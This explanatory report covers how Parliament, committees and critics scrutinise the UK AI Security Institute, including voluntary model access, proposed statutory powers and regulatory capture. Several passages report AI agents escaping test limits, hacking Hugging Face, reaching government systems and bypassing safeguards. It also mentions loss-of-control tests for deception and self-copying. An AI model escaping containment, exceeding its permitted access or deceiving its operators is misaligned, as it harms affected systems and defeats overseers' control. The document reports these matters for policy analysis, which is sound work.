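# Parliamentary scrutiny and outside critiques of the UK AI Security Institute

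## What the institute does and who can hold it to account

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Most of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The developers of these models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute has no legal power over these companies and tests their models with their permission. It passes its findings to ministers, who decide whether to act.

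### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023 and backed with £100 million. The Taskforce hired a research team, and in November 2023 ministers turned that team into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. The Taskforce's other jobs, finding public-sector uses for AI and building up British capability, stayed with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In the founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave the new body the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. They expected its early tests to cover four areas:

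- abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, for instance in cyber-attacks or in chemical and biological science;
- effects on society, among them manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy;
- the strength of a system's safeguards, which testers measure by attacking them;
- loss of control, meaning signs that a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

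One argument for having a government test advanced models was that most testing took place inside the companies that made them, and no outsider could verify the results. Another was that some tests require knowledge of weapons or security work that only a state holds.

Ministers said the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". A regulator is a body with legal power to set or enforce rules. The institute's tests have no pass mark. It does not certify any system as safe, and it takes no responsibility for a developer's decision to release one. It produces advice and published research. For example, in September 2026, Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) gave MPs an AISI finding from May that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The minister used the figure to explain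 why the government's ability to secure and control such systems had to advance too.

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter ten days later to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (the SIT Committee), Kyle (2025) listed the risks it would concentrate on: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The remit still covered possible dangers from the models themselves, as well as from people misusing them. It excluded bias and freedom of speech, which Kyle assigned to other programmes in the department. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, Kyle presented this as no real change, since the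 new name matched "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, in which ministers included bias and discrimination among the things to evaluate, and critics of the remit have objected to the narrowing ever since.

### Testing before release, by permission

Much of the argument about the institute concerns pre-deployment testing, which is testing a model before its developer releases it. The developer can then still repair a fault or strengthen a safeguard. The timing matters most for open-weight models, whose underlying files anyone can download, because they are difficult to control once released. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), who regard the institute as highly effective, credit its pre-deployment work with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities.

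To do this work the institute needs models that developers have not yet released. It has only voluntary access, which a developer can delay, limit or withdraw. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute relies on the companies' goodwill. In October 2026 Narayan told MPs that the government had spent the previous weeks talking to developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that AISI scientists were now evaluating the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon.

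### What the Bletchley participants agreed

Critics and defenders of voluntary access both appeal to an agreement on testing that governments and companies reached at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The attending countries adopted the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, and a smaller group reached the testing agreement on the second. The text of that agreement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a chair's statement, which is the host's record of what the participants acknowledged and not a treaty or contract.

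Ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union took part. The ten companies that took part were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Neither China nor any Chinese company is on the list.

Governments and developers acknowledged that it was critical to assess the risks of new models rigorously "before and after they are deployed". Developers accepted responsibility for designing and running safety tests and for dealing with the vulnerabilities they found. Governments recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". These evaluations should also happen before and after deployment, and focus mainly on dangers to national security, public safety and society. Governments also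 planned to invest in their own testing capacity and to share results with other countries where it was safe. Britain contributed the institute, whose first milestone was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024.

No company promised to hand over a model. The statement sets no deadline for access, no minimum testing period and no penalty, and it does not commit companies to hold back a release until testing is finished. The governments' role covers only models "developed within their countries" and follows "locally applicable legal frameworks". This limit matters a good deal for Britain because most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms beyond British jurisdiction, as MPs pointed out in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Britain also has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The participants added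 that none of this reduced governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries, which leaves Britain free to act but does not oblige developers to help.

The UK government described the outcome in bolder terms in its press release that day, announcing a move away from leaving responsibility for the safety of frontier models "solely with the companies". That statement, the ten company names and the words "before and after" support reading the agreement as a promise by developers to submit their models. On the wording alone, though, it is better read as a declaration of shared aims, because its verbs are mostly "recognise", "acknowledge" and "plan". A company that attended and then refused a test would still be expected to explain why.

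The companies' plainest promise of access was an earlier, separate one. The UK government's founding paper for the institute says that leading companies had pledged "priority access" to the Taskforce earlier in 2023. Ministers wrote only that they would "seek" the same access for the institute, the Taskforce's successor, and did not treat the pledge as carrying over automatically.

### Which department answers for it

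The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, is responsible for the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke that department up. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet on the reorganisation, responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. A government press release two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, instead named the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two accounts are compatible, since that office is a new structure containing 10 Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. The institute's government web page now lists it simply as part of the Cabinet Office.

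Two things have made it harder to see which department is responsible for the institute. The first is Narayan's joint post as AI minister. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the AI minister serves both the Prime Minister's office and the enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which has AI growth, investment and infrastructure but not the institute. Narayan speaks about AISI for the Cabinet Office, which issued the October statement in both Houses. Louise Haigh is the minister in overall charge of the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). The second is the institute's own website. On 30 November 2026 its directors posted an open letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), on a page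 whose footer still placed AISI within DSIT, four months after ministers had announced that department's abolition.

The government also has a new AI Taskforce, separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. It is responsible for driving the government's overall AI strategy, including the use of AI in public services, and its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, would be both its Vice-Chair and the Taskforce's security adviser.

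No Act of Parliament establishes AISI or sets out its duties or powers, so a government could merge, shrink or close it without passing a law.

### Who can check its work

Select committees do the most visible checking. These cross-party groups of MPs or peers take evidence, question government and publish recommendations. Commons committees can send for "persons, papers and records", and they can formally summon a private citizen or a company executive in Britain, though a summons has no force against an executive who stays in California. Their power over government is weaker. Ministers attend by convention, civil servants speak on their ministers' behalf, and a committee can do little to obtain a document that a minister is determined to withhold.

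Parliament can still question the institute, AI companies and their former employees at one hearing. On 13 October 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, as described in its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how the companies work with the institute. AISI then appeared alongside senior officials. The committee's report, published five weeks later, listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models. The government normally has two months to respond to such a report, the period given in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), and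 may reject everything in it.

Committee chairs also write letters, with mixed results. On 4 September 2026 Onwurah sent Narayan a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking among other things whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Onwurah asked for a reply within two weeks and intended to publish it. That same month the BIST Committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied with general statements and a copy of the minister's own article for *The Times*. Letters can also get documents released. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence session* (2025), the government published an internal Cabinet Office review of data breaches, two years after commissioning it, because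 Onwurah had asked.

The reorganisation left the institute awkwardly placed for this kind of scrutiny. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that the SIT Committee would lose "Innovation" from its name and keep an official remit over the Government Office for Science alone. By late September it had become the Science and Technology Committee, the name used on its *Machinery of government changes* (2026) page. The BIST Committee examines the business department and its associated bodies. Neither remit includes the Cabinet Office, which the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee has usually scrutinised. In practice committees can look beyond their remits, and the October hearing went ahead without difficulty. But the committees that know most about AI are not formally responsible for following the institute's budget and management.

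Any MP or peer can also put a written question to a minister, who must give some answer on the public record, usually within days. Written questions are a quick way to establish a date, a sum or a policy. But the minister chooses how much to say and can withhold information on grounds of cost or national security. In July 2025, an MP asked how the institute's remit differed from that of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI. Clark (2025) replied three days later, in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, with four short points, most of which described the two bodies in general terms.

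The National Audit Office, which audits government spending on behalf of Parliament, can investigate in more depth. It has a legal right to see departments' documents and can examine whether a public body gives value for money. Its reports go to the Commons Public Accounts Committee, which questions the officials responsible. By law it may not challenge the merits of a policy, so it could examine whether AISI spends its budget well and meets ministers' aims, but not whether ministers were right to rely on voluntary access.

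The Freedom of Information Act covers the institute as part of a government department. Anyone can request recorded information, the department should normally reply within 20 working days, and a refused applicant can appeal to the Information Commissioner. However, the exemptions cover much of what a body like this holds. Departments can withhold material whose release would harm national security or commercial interests, and material that a company supplied in confidence. Anything that came from the intelligence agencies is exempt outright, including material from the National Cyber Security Centre, a part of GCHQ that works with the institute. A request is therefore more likely to produce contracts, staffing figures and redacted correspondence than unpublished test results.

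Think tanks and journalists have no formal powers. They rely on published documents, information requests and people willing to talk, and they often supply the evidence that committees later put to ministers. Unlike the auditors, they may also question whether the policy itself is sound.

Critics have made four charges against the institute. It has no power to make developers hand over models or act on test results. It depends so heavily on the companies it tests that it risks regulatory capture, where a public body comes to serve the industry it monitors. Its focus on security leaves out harms that AI already does to people, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. It discloses too little for Parliament or the public to judge its work. Ministers, the institute and some outsiders mainly respond that it knows things about the most advanced models that few others in any government know,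 and that developers share so much with it because it is not a regulator.

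## The case that the institute needs legal powers behind it

Two Commons committees have made the fullest case for giving the institute legal backing. In May 2024 the SIT Committee praised AISI's researchers but feared that companies were keeping unreleased models from them. In November 2026 the BIST Committee called the institute's work "invaluable" and listed ten gaps in the framework around it. The governing party had a majority on both committees, the Conservatives in 2024 and Labour in 2026, so ministers could not easily dismiss either report as an opposition attack.

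### The warning in 2024

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) concluded an inquiry that began in October 2022 and heard 33 witnesses. With a general election approaching, the MPs addressed their recommendations to whichever party won. They wrote that the institute had an "impressive and growing team" and, though not a regulator, had played a "decisive role" in shaping Britain's approach to regulation.

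Testing mattered to the committee partly because public policy usually relies on people being able to examine the reasons for a decision, and with some AI models nobody can. The MPs recommended accepting that these models would stay unexplainable and concentrating on checking their outputs. That makes access more important, because an outsider who can neither follow a model's reasoning nor test its outputs has to take the developer's word. Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, told the committee that the government was wary of relying on companies' own tests. Mian cited the commercial pressure to release quickly and the familiar problem of companies "marking their own homework".

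By then the institute had published results for five models, all of which were already public. Politico had reported that only Google DeepMind had let it test a model before release, and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had not confirmed to the Commons which models the institute would test before release. The committee said the reported difficulties, "if accurate", were "a major concern". It thought testing public models was worthwhile, but said that releasing new ones "without the promised independent assessment" would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to win public trust.

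The qualification was fair, because the MPs had press reports and a minister's silence to go on and had not established that any company had refused. They therefore asked for the facts. They wanted the government to publish:

- which models AISI had tested before release, how it had tested them and, in summary, what it had found;
- what developers had changed as a result, and whether any had declined to make a change that somebody asked for;
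- which models the institute had failed to obtain, and why;
- the name of any developer that had refused access, with its justification.

Naming a company requires no new law, puts pressure on a developer that cares about its reputation, and gives Parliament evidence of whether the voluntary system works. But it is a weak sanction. The committee said a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley Park. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative at the summit, had told the MPs that developers agreed to work with governments on pre-deployment testing "for the most extreme risks". The published statement is looser than Clifford's account, and a company that ministers named could fairly have replied that it had never promised to hand over a model. Ministers would also have had to embarrass a company whose permission the institute needed for its next test.

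Even so, the committee did not call for immediate legislation. It said the next government should "stand ready" to introduce an AI law if voluntary commitments and existing regulators' powers proved insufficient. It wanted ministers to publish the criteria for deciding whether to legislate and report to Parliament every quarter on whether developments had met them.

The Conservative government had already said in February 2024 that it would legislate for the most capable models if existing protections were no longer adequate, if it lacked confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. Under that test, a developer's refusal to provide a model would count as evidence for legislation. Donelan told the committee that "every Government will have to legislate eventually" and that the difficulty was timing,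 because a hurried law could be wrong and stifle innovation.

### What the government promised in reply

The Labour government elected in July 2024 replied the following January, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's special report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). Ministers went further on legislation than the MPs had. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the government agreed that Britain needed an AI-specific law and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models.

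They also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, setting out its existence, duties or powers in an Act of Parliament. According to Whittaker's summary of the reply in *Governance of AI*, the purpose was to strengthen the institute's role in leading voluntary collaboration with developers and coordinating AI safety work internationally. The promise is modest, because an Act could stop a minister from closing the institute at will and require it to report to Parliament, while leaving every company free to refuse it a model. People who call for a "statutory footing" may mean either this kind of security or a power to compel companies.

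The government did not supply the names the committee wanted. It said the institute was working with several developers but that many details were commercially sensitive. A year later an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models under test, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

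In a statement on 3 February 2025, ministers repeated the promise of a law that would place "binding requirements" on the "handful of companies" building the most powerful systems and strengthen the institute's role (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The law would build on commitments that 16 developers made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which included identifying and managing severe risks from their models.

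No such law was in place when the BIST Committee reported 21 months later. Governments of both main parties had accepted that legislation would come, and Labour had said what it would contain. The SIT Committee's cautious position in 2024 was that Britain should give voluntary commitments a chance and be ready to replace them. That approach required somebody to decide when the commitments had failed. Because ministers did not say which models the institute had been refused access to, Parliament had little basis for making that decision.

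### Ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026 as the first report of a longer inquiry. Its MPs presented safety law as a condition of economic growth. They cited estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output. They argued that Britain would get those gains only if businesses and the public trusted AI enough to use it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. In those incidents, AI agents had broken out of test environments, gained access to government systems and bypassed safeguards. The MPs were directly answering ministers who fear that regulation will slow growth, but the productivity figures estimate what AI might contribute, not how much of that a safety law would secure.

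The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. Nobody has defined which harms are acceptable or the thresholds at which a risk becomes too great.
2. The state has no statutory powers to obtain access to models.
3. Companies' safety claims do not receive independent verification.
4. Controls are too weak on how developers train models, use them internally before release and keep them contained.
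5. Developers do not have to provide proof of safety before releasing a model.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The state lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. The rules on liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The MPs thought no single measure could close all ten. They suggested that five approaches might have to work together: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. A targeted law requires a company to do particular things, such as submit a model for testing, whereas a general duty makes it responsible for preventing harm and could cover dangers that Parliament had not foreseen. A general duty would also leave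 more for courts to settle afterwards. The committee asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together, and said that regulation would have to become more flexible to keep up with the technology.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The committee argues for legal powers because a company that cooperates only by choice can still launch a model that the institute has not seen, keep quiet about an incident, or go ahead as planned "when public and company safety assessments differ". The last is the most important, because a developer could give the institute every model on time and still reject its conclusions. Access, however, gets most of the attention in public debate.

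Suppose AISI finds that an unreleased model gives serious help to someone planning a cyber-attack, but the developer thinks its safeguards are good enough. Ministers have no specific power to delay the release, so the company decides. The company may be right, but it has money at stake in the release, and many of the people a mistake would harm, such as patients at a hospital whose computers fail, may never have used its product.

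More testing would not settle the disagreement. Researchers can measure how often a model completes an attack, and perhaps estimate how many more attacks would follow from its release, but whether the benefits justify that risk is a question of values. The committee concluded that such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with research informing them. MPs can question a minister who accepts too much risk or too little, and voters can remove the government, but they have no comparable power over a company's board.

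This is a good argument for public authority over the largest risks even if developers behave responsibly, but it depends on ministers using that authority well. The government that would decide whether a model was too dangerous also wants investment from the companies and productivity from their products, and it could approve a risky release for those reasons. This is why the first gap on the list matters so much to the others. If ministers had to publish their thresholds in advance, Parliament could compare each decision with them. Without published thresholds, a law would transfer the decision from a company to a minister but not make it much easier to check.

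The committee saw the matter as urgent because it believed frontier AI was advancing faster than the ability to manage its risks. Eleven days later, the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, warning that AI might outgrow people's ability to supervise and control it if development continued as it was, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. Andy Burnham read the warning to MPs, as transcribed in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. That figure depends partly on whether victims recognise the use of AI and are willing to report attacks, so it is weaker evidence of danger than it first appears.

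### The powers that bear on the institute

#### Access to models

A statutory power of access would let a public body require developers to supply models for testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute's way of working, which centred on early access, had "been under threat".

A legal power that required only "access" would achieve little. A company could comply while giving testers an early version that differs from the one it sells, allowing them only a few days, or withholding the version without safeguards that testers need to see what the model can do. A law as loosely worded as the Bletchley statement would allow all of this. Parliament would have to define which models the power covered, when developers had to supply them and in what form, or let a regulator do so in a code it could update.

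A right to examine models shortly before release would come too late for some risks, because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so after escaping the limits of a test. Byrne told Burnham that the urgent debate was now about companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop", which happens inside the developer. This is presumably why the committee treated training, internal use and containment as a separate gap.

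#### Independent verification

Besides describing what a model can do, developers claim that their safeguards block certain requests, that their monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent, or that their security would prevent a model from being stolen. Checking these claims can require internal records and conversations with staff as well as access to the model.

Burnham, the Prime Minister, has accepted the principle that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively, perhaps from inside the companies. It was one of four principles he announced on 30 November. Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's published work on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions are reasonable, since a full description of a safeguard could help someone defeat it. But when a company decides what to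 remove, the public cannot tell whether it is protecting security or hiding an embarrassing result. A law could give that decision to someone else, or at least ensure that a public authority saw the complete version.

#### Evidence before release

Today the institute has to look for dangers with only the time and access a developer allows, and the developer can release the model whatever the institute finds. Requiring evidence of safety would put the burden on the developer, much as a drug company has to submit trial results before it can sell a medicine.

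The comparison with medicines is limited. A medicine has a stated use and doctors can observe its effects on patients in a trial, while the BIST Committee itself said frontier AI differs from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes. No set of tests can prove that a general-purpose model will never do serious harm, so a literal demand for proof would amount to a ban. A workable requirement would have developers show that they had run specified tests, that the results fell below published thresholds and that someone independent had checked them. Requiring evidence before release would therefore be largely a paperwork exercise without the committee's proposals for verification and risk thresholds.

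#### Incident reports

No test before release will find every fault, so testers also need to learn from what goes wrong afterwards. But a company has reason to keep quiet about a failure, because it bears the embarrassment while its competitors and the public get most of the benefit of knowing. There is therefore a good case for requiring companies by law to report failures.

In the House of Commons letter of September 2026 about the Hugging Face hack, Onwurah also asked Narayan which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the minister thought them adequate. When the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry in October, it said it would examine the protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against the evidence on safety testing and incident reporting. In November it said that Britain had no mandatory incident reporting. The committee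 and the government are probably closer on this than on the other four powers. Prime Minister Burnham's principle of transparency includes developers reporting incidents rapidly, although he did not say that a British law would require it.

#### The power to stop a release

Only the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment would let the state act on a disagreement with a developer. The committee included restrictions in its description of the gap, which leaves room for measures short of a ban, such as limiting a dangerous model to approved customers until its developer repairs a safeguard.

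Such a power could do considerable harm. A mistaken order would deprive British businesses and researchers of a useful model, and a minister could block a product for political reasons. Published thresholds, time limits and a right of appeal would reduce both dangers. An order also cannot retrieve copies of an open-weight model after release, so the decision has to come before then. The committee listed irreversible releases separately, and noted that Chinese developers were producing more and more open-weight models. A British order would have limited force against developers abroad, and ministers give this objection a good deal of weight.

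### Support beyond the committees

Other parliamentarians have complained about the absence of enforcement, though not always in relation to the institute. In a Westminster Hall debate on 10 December 2025 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025), the MP Iqbal Mohamed said that regulators can audit a service provided by people but have no equivalent means of enforcement when an AI tool provides it. He wanted Parliament to extend both the scope of regulation and how it is enforced. His argument supports stronger AI law in general, but it concerns services that people use, so it does not show that AISI needs a right to see unreleased models.

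A speaker in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 came closer to the committees' argument. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), the peer compared AI with nuclear technology, which also has both civilian and military uses, but noted that governments developed early nuclear technology while private companies were developing AI. The peer thought this difference, along with a fear of impeding growth, partly explained ministers' "regulatory squeamishness". The peer added that the government was legislating on cyber security across the economy but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety". The comparison helps to explain the demand for access, since a government that does not build a dangerous technology itself has to learn what it can do from the companies that do.

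Researchers and lawmakers again called for legislation at an event in Parliament on 7 September 2026. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, reported that speakers wanted licences for advanced AI, safeguards in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and a statutory footing for the institute. The event was about the risks of superintelligent AI, so its speakers were likely to favour strong measures, and their views are not a guide to opinion among MPs or researchers as a whole.

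More surprising support has come from inside the industry. Burnham told MPs that people at the leading developers, whom the Prime Minister had spoken to directly, had become worried about the pace of development and thought "intervention is needed". They did not necessarily mean a British law, since a company may want rules that bind all its competitors but oppose a national requirement that applies in only one market.

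Ministers have moved closer to the committees' view of the problem but have not adopted their solution. In September Narayan told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Byrne said that Burnham's four principles (human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good) echoed much of the committee's report. The principles do overlap with the report on verification and incidents, but they include no statutory right of access and no power for ministers to halt a release, and Burnham offered them as the start of an international conversation. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests, arguing that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it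 acted alone.

### Who should hold the powers

Supporters of legislation agree on many of the powers the state should have, but much less on who should hold them. The simplest design would give them to AISI, which already has the testers. The people who understood a result could then act on it without first persuading another organisation. But the institute would become a regulator, and companies might treat its scientists as inspectors who could use anything they learned against the companies. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as already treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

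The BIST Committee's summary points towards dividing responsibilities between the institute and the government. The MPs stressed that AISI is not a regulator, wanted to protect and strengthen the voluntary cooperation on which it relies, and assigned decisions about acceptable risk to the government. On that reading, the institute would continue to test and advise, while ministers, or a regulator answerable to them, would have the power to compel a company or stop a release. The summary names no such regulator. Cooperation and compulsion are compatible, because the state can hold a power in reserve while everyday dealings stay voluntary, and a company has more reason to cooperate when it knows what will happen if it does not. However, developers may see AISI's scientists as little different from inspectors if the scientists report to them.

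Another possibility is to rely on existing regulators. In its reply to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the government said that regulators were usually best placed to apply rules to AI in sectors they already understood, while the planned law would deal with the most powerful models. That makes sense for a medical device or a lending decision, but a general-purpose model can be used in every sector at once. The committee also doubted that regulators had the resources. It calculated that if 14 regulators equally shared the £10 million on offer to help them prepare for AI, each would receive the equivalent of about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain.

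The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, and it wants one created. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reported that the new body should have "teeth" and cover the whole AI supply chain. Its job would be much wider than the BIST Committee's access and release powers require, since it would deal with everyday uses of AI as well as the most advanced models. It would also have to recruit people who can test frontier models, or borrow them from AISI.

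The speakers who asked in September for licensing and a statutory footing may have wanted the institute to issue the licences, but neither proposal requires the other. Parliament could put AISI in statute as an independent testing body, with a secure budget and a duty to publish, and give the licensing to another body. It could also create a licensing authority and leave the institute as it is, but the authority would then depend for technical advice on an organisation that ministers could still close without a vote.

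## The case that it is too close to the companies it tests

A law could oblige developers to hand over their models without making the people who test them any more independent. Critics say the institute already relies on the companies too much, hires from them, loses people to them and sees AI much as they do. They often call all of this regulatory capture, but a public body can depend on a company and still criticise it, and two people who once worked in the same laboratory can disagree about how dangerous its products are. The charge contains separate claims, which need different evidence:

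- Dependence means that the institute needs something a company can refuse. The terms of access are enough to show that. To show harm, a critic would need a finding that officials softened, delayed or dropped to keep a company's cooperation, and the proof would probably be in drafts and emails.
- Movement of people between the institute, the rest of government and the companies is a matter of employment records. Harm would mean a decision that favoured a past or future employer, or rules too weak to prevent one.
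- A shared outlook means that members of one small circle decide which dangers count. The evidence would be who chose the risks to test, whom they consulted, and whether outsiders have ever changed their minds.

### The Lords' warning

Three months after ministers founded the institute, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". Capture could happen through lobbying, or because officials who lacked technical knowledge came to rely on a few private experts for advice on policy and standards. Groupthink, where nobody systematically challenges the dominant view, could have a similar effect. The committee feared rules that served a few companies at the public's expense, for instance by keeping new competitors out.

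Several of the Lords' witnesses thought the largest companies would exaggerate distant dangers so that government would write rules only large companies could afford to follow. Critics of AISI today usually have a different fear, that a tester will go easy on its partners. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned of a "government-protected cartel". The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, said that dominant firms might distract policymakers with improbable risks. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and stood to gain from lighter rules, so its warning deserves as much scepticism as the developers' own warnings. Experts with no link to the industry are hard to find, and even Neil Lawrence, an academic who told the peers of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", holds Cambridge's DeepMind chair in machine learning.

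The committee accepted this and wanted government to have more contact with industry, under stronger safeguards. Its summary called for them in both the technology department and the institute. The measures it suggested were:

- measuring how new policies and standards affect competition;
- having people argue against proposals, and inviting outside criticism, before officials settle on them;
- training officials so that they depend less on company experts;
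- publishing proposed technical standards and benchmarks for consultation.

Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, had answered a question about capture in November 2023, before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported. According to the committee's transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Camrose said that ministers would not have done a good job if the only companies to succeed in AI were those that had succeeded before. The minister hoped that skills, computing power and public trust in AI would help newcomers. Camrose also acknowledged criticism that large companies had dominated the guest list at Bletchley Park, and explained that they were the closest to producing frontier models. The answer concerned competition and left open whether officials could judge a developer independently. The peers noted in their report that the minister had not suggested any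 stronger governance.

### Where the staff come from and where they go

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce and then the institute, told the peers that the main reason for hiring from industry was that "the frontier is very much defined by private companies" (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, September 2023). Over the previous decade, leading academics had moved into start-ups to get enough money and computing power. When Hogarth arrived, the technology department had one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had left a PhD to advise the Secretary of State. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce had ten people with expertise in frontier AI and was trying to recruit more from universities and developers. Such experts could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector.

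This is a good answer to complaints about hiring. A government without such people would have to accept whatever companies told it about their models, which is the dependence critics want to end. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute still attracts top specialists on lower salaries. Someone who takes a large pay cut to leave a company may no longer be loyal to it, but the pay gap also gives them a strong reason to go back.

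Geoffrey Irving's career shows how people move between AI companies, government and research organisations. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalled leading research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking his first government job at the institute, where he was chief scientist. By 13 October 2026 he had left the institute and appeared before MPs as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, according to the witness list in the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed him, described Resolution as a new research organisation working on superintelligence alignment, or how to ensure that AI far more capable than people acts as they intend. Irving therefore left for a research organisation rather than a company whose models the institute tests. His interviewer,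 Tom Reed, was a former colleague, which is a small sign of how few people work in the field.

Later that afternoon, Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gave evidence for the company. He had been Rishi Sunak's Downing Street chief of staff when Sunak's government created the institute. The next panel included the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, who had been Sunak's adviser on AI. The committee listed only the witnesses' current posts, so its agenda did not show these connections. Jade Leung, the institute's Vice-Chair, had worked on governance at OpenAI.

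These careers show that developers can hire people who know how ministers and officials think and whom to call. That is valuable even if those people never ask for anything improper, and a small consumer group or university department can rarely afford to hire such people. The careers do not show that anybody did a company a favour.

### How government handles conflicts of interest

Hogarth had personal investments in AI companies when he joined the Taskforce. He told the peers that he had reviewed them all with Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, and agreed measures that included selling shares. He said there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then giving up valuable holdings. The Lords committee was reassured by how seriously officials had treated the matter, and said there was no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and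 later changes in policy.

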